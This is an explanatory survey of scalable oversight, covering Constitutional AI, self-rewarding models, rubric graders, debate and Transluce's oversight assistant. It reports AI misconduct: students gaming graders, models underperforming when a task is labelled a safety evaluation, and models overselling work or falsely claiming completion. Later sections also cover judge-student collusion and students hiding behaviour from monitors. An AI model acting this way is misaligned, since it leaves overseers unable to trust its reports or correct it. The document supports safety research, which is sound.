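| Debate | Verdicts | Judge often frozen, opponent retrained | On-policy | Rewards | Judging debates | Opponent's arguments and the verdicts |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judgements made with a model's help | Retrained | On-policy | Rewards | Judging outputs | A trained assistant for each level |
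| Prover-verifier games | Scores | Retrained every round | On-policy | Rewards | Correct answers | Retraining the verifier |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Revised responses | Frozen | Fixed | Copies | Written principles | Four critiques and revisions per prompt |
| Constitutional AI, second stage | Preferences | Frozen | On-policy | Rewards | Principles, plus labels for helpfulness | Comparisons and a preference model |
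| Self-rewarding | Scores | Retrained with the student | On-policy, in rounds | Rewards | Seed examples | Twelve gradings per prompt |
| Rubric grading | A score for each criterion | Often frozen | On-policy | Rewards | Rubrics or reference answers | Grading every output |

A student trained to copy its supervisor's answers stays close to the supervisor's level and repeats its errors. Rewarding the student according to the supervisor's verdicts on its answers lets it go beyond that level, but also lets it exploit errors the supervisor fails to notice.

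Keeping the supervisor fixed makes a training run easier to reproduce, but it also gives the student time to learn to exploit the supervisor's weaknesses. Retraining the supervisor can remove those weaknesses. However, if the retraining relies on the student's own judgements, both models can develop the same errors, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. Developers also choose between a fixed dataset, which they can inspect and reuse, and on-policy data, which the student generates during training. On-policy data includes the student's own mistakes, but new outputs need grading throughout training.

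Human judgement has the widest effect when people write it as a rule, because one rule can shape thousands of comparisons, though a badly worded rule can affect just as many. With limited computation, developers must choose between labelling carefully and labelling more examples. Self-rewarding training, for example, scores each of four answers to a prompt three times. Scoring each answer once would cover three times as many prompts with the same amount of scoring, but the results would be noisier.

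### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm, although people still labelled responses for helpfulness. On harm, people contributed 16 short principles and a few worked examples. The first stage distils critique and revision into the student:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone designed to provoke a harmful response, such as a request to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
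2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a new random choice of principle each time.
4. A pretrained model trains to give the revised answers directly. It also trains on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, so that it stays useful.

Training a student on a model's revised answers resembles one round of amplification and distillation, since the student copies what the model produces when it has extra steps to critique and revise. The critiques may contribute less than the revisions. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without criticising it first, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

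In the second stage, the fine-tuned student writes two responses to each prompt. A pretrained model from the same series, so roughly as capable as the student, gives the probability that each response is the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. These probabilities become soft labels for about 183,000 comparisons. A preference model (also called a reward model) trains on these and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The student then trains to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

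Soft labels worked much better than firm choices. When the grader reasoned before choosing, it judged more accurately, but its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and the student learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore forced these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. A preference model that fits a label p exactly gives the better response a lead of

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

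which is 4.6 points for a label of 0.99 and only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Clamping keeps the direction of each judgement while removing most of the reward for pushing further in that direction.

At the same level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the assistant trained with Constitutional AI less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Constitutional AI, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Too much training led to over-optimisation, where the assistant became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

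People can usually tell whether a response is harmful, so this is evidence that a model can take over labelling that people could have done, but little evidence about whether it can do labelling that they could not. Bai and colleagues expect the approach to extend to more powerful systems only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to the student's and the supervisor stays aligned with what people intend.

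### Students that grade themselves

The grader in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the student improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for both jobs, so the grader is always exactly as strong as the student and changes with it. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept those whose ranking of the answers agreed with people's. Each round then had four steps:

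1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The student writes four answers to each.
3. The student scores every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and takes the average.
4. The student trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo before the first round of self-grading, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Its gradings also agreed more closely with human rankings after training. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. The model also had some outside supervision, because Claude 2, another company's model, compared checkpoints to determine when to stop each training run.

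*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which the reward for a response is the log-probability the student itself assigns to it. If training also applies the usual KL penalty, with strength β and the current model as its reference, the ideal result of one round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\beta} = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

This kind of self-reward has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on whole responses. It makes the student favor its likelier answer even more, which removes random errors but entrenches systematic ones. With β = 1 and two possible answers, a student that gives the right one a probability of 60% moves to 69% after one round and 84% after two, while a student that starts at 40% falls to 31% and then 16%.

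Later work tries to improve the grader along with the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the same model also judges its own judgements, because a grader that stops improving makes reward hacking more likely. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade individual steps to address the weakness in mathematics. Neither change brings in information from outside the model during the loop.

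### Rubrics as a source of information

A rubric can give a grader information that the student lacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a question with a reference answer and writes a weighted checklist. Each item is labeled essential, important or optional, or warns of a common pitfall. For a question about chest pain, an essential item might be that the response tells the patient to seek emergency care. Checking for that advice takes far less skill than answering the question, so a grader weaker than the student can still be useful if the rubric is right.

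*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train models that write research reports. A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, then

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The last three terms reward the report's format, its citations and the student's use of search tools. A tidy report with good citations that meets none of the criteria could score 0.5, as much as a report that meets every criterion and fails at everything else. Rubrics make such trade-offs visible, unlike an ordinary reward model, but someone still has to choose appropriate weights.

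Some designs reduce what the grader has to judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader gives no, half or full credit when it has a correct answer to compare with. When a program can do the scoring, the grader only extracts the relevant value from the response for the program to score. The student in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) instead writes its own rubric and is rewarded partly for meeting it. This gives it an incentive to write a few trivial criteria, so training also rewards answers that satisfy a trusted rubric the student did not write.

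Besides favouring models like themselves, graders sometimes invent criteria, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). One remedy is to train the grader on expert judgement. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the grader learns from a copy of itself that can see an expert's rubric, labelled to show which response each criterion favours. The copy acts as the supervisor, and its only advantage is the labelled rubric. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people. If all of the grader's attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, the grader revises one of them with guidance on the key points. The method also learns rubrics, and it never tests a rubric on a revision that the rubric helped to produce.

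A grader's accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well it trains a student. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared graders and students that all had 4 billion parameters. When graders answered without reasoning first, students of trained graders peaked at a rating of 961 and students of untrained graders at 476. When graders reasoned first, the trained grader's student peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the untrained grader's student. In another test, the most accurate grader did not produce the best student. Developers who choose a grader from a leaderboard may therefore choose badly, and may not notice unless they have a better judge to evaluate the student.

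### Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight

All these graders work best where somebody can write a reliable rubric or principle. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes amplified oversight for cases where nobody can. The goal is to make a human's feedback on a single output as good as it would be if that person understood all the AI system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, a lawyer might take months to check a contract of several thousand pages, but only minutes to judge a few lines that a second model has flagged as flawed.

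The company planned to concentrate on debate. It was more hopeful about using debate to improve the training signal than about controlling how a student generalises from a flawed one. Its plan lists unsolved problems, including debaters that call a claim true in one line of argument and false in another. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater asks about the claim to a copy of its opponent that cannot remember the current argument. A harder problem is that some good judgements rest on statistical patterns that no short argument can convey.

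Even if debate works, running a debate for every training example would be too expensive. The plan therefore uses a limited amount of expensive oversight to build cheap AI judges. These judges will typically be weaker than the student, so the last step of the pipeline again relies on weak supervision. One proposal is to have the previous generation of model, which is already aligned, judge the next.

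A misaligned judge might collude with the student by ignoring its bad behaviour, but it would have to do so consistently to protect a particular behaviour. If it flags the behaviour half the time, the chance that ten independent instances all go unflagged is about 0.1%. Developers can test for collusion by slightly altering real outputs to add known failures, and paraphrase the student's outputs to disrupt hidden signals. The plan also advises caution about training on a monitor's verdicts, since the student may learn to hide what the monitor checks for, as happened in Google's small run with a penalty on shortcuts.

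### A model trained to answer questions about another model

Transluce, a research organisation, wants to get its training signal from experiments instead of judgements. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes its plan for an assistant that answers questions about a particular "subject model", such as when that model deliberately underperforms. The assistant would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the subject model, then practise harder oversight tasks with rewards that a program can verify, and finally learn to take questions in ordinary language.

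Each experiment is a short Python program. For instance, a program that tests for deliberate underperformance takes a description of a type of task and has a model generate 20 examples. The subject does each example twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. A judge model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average drops by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. The assistant trains to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. For example, given that the drop exceeded 1.5 points, it would have to suggest a type of task that could have caused it.

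Suppose 2% of task types produce such a drop. Searching at random would take 50 runs on average, or 2,000 replies from the subject. An assistant whose suggestions are right half the time would take two runs on average, or 80 replies. A person could then rerun the program to confirm the finding.

Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the true output. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the subject, or even able to judge its work. But people still have to decide whether a program measures what they meant to ask. In the example, the judge model could misrate replies, or the label could change the subject's style without the subject intending to underperform. The final stage also has to teach the assistant to turn questions into programs, which also needs supervision. Transluce published this as a vision with a staged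 plan to test its riskiest parts, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works.

### What is known about production use

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim is a single sentence and is not based on a survey of system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), so it is weak evidence about what companies do internally.

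The claim fits the best-known experiments. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment on competition maths, and Anthropic's production trial of a weak-to-strong method produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise. OpenAI's code reviewer is used daily, but mainly to help people check code. The claim is easier to defend for structured protocols such as debate than for AI feedback in general. Bai and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as a way of scaling supervision, and under that broader definition, any company that trains its products on a model's preference labels would be a counterexample.

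Companies already rely on models to supervise models in a less formal way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An OpenAI researcher known as roon, quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, wrote of the company's Astra model that "we have really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output. In this case the supervisor is the student's equal, and people lack the time to do the reading themselves. *Comprehension Audits* expects the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does.

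Opinions differ on how well current training works. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that a program cannot easily check. We would expect this behavior if graders rewarded the appearance of success, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that graders caused it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

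Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, assessed current methods as a private citizen in November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if developers do not slow down, so those few generations could pass quickly.
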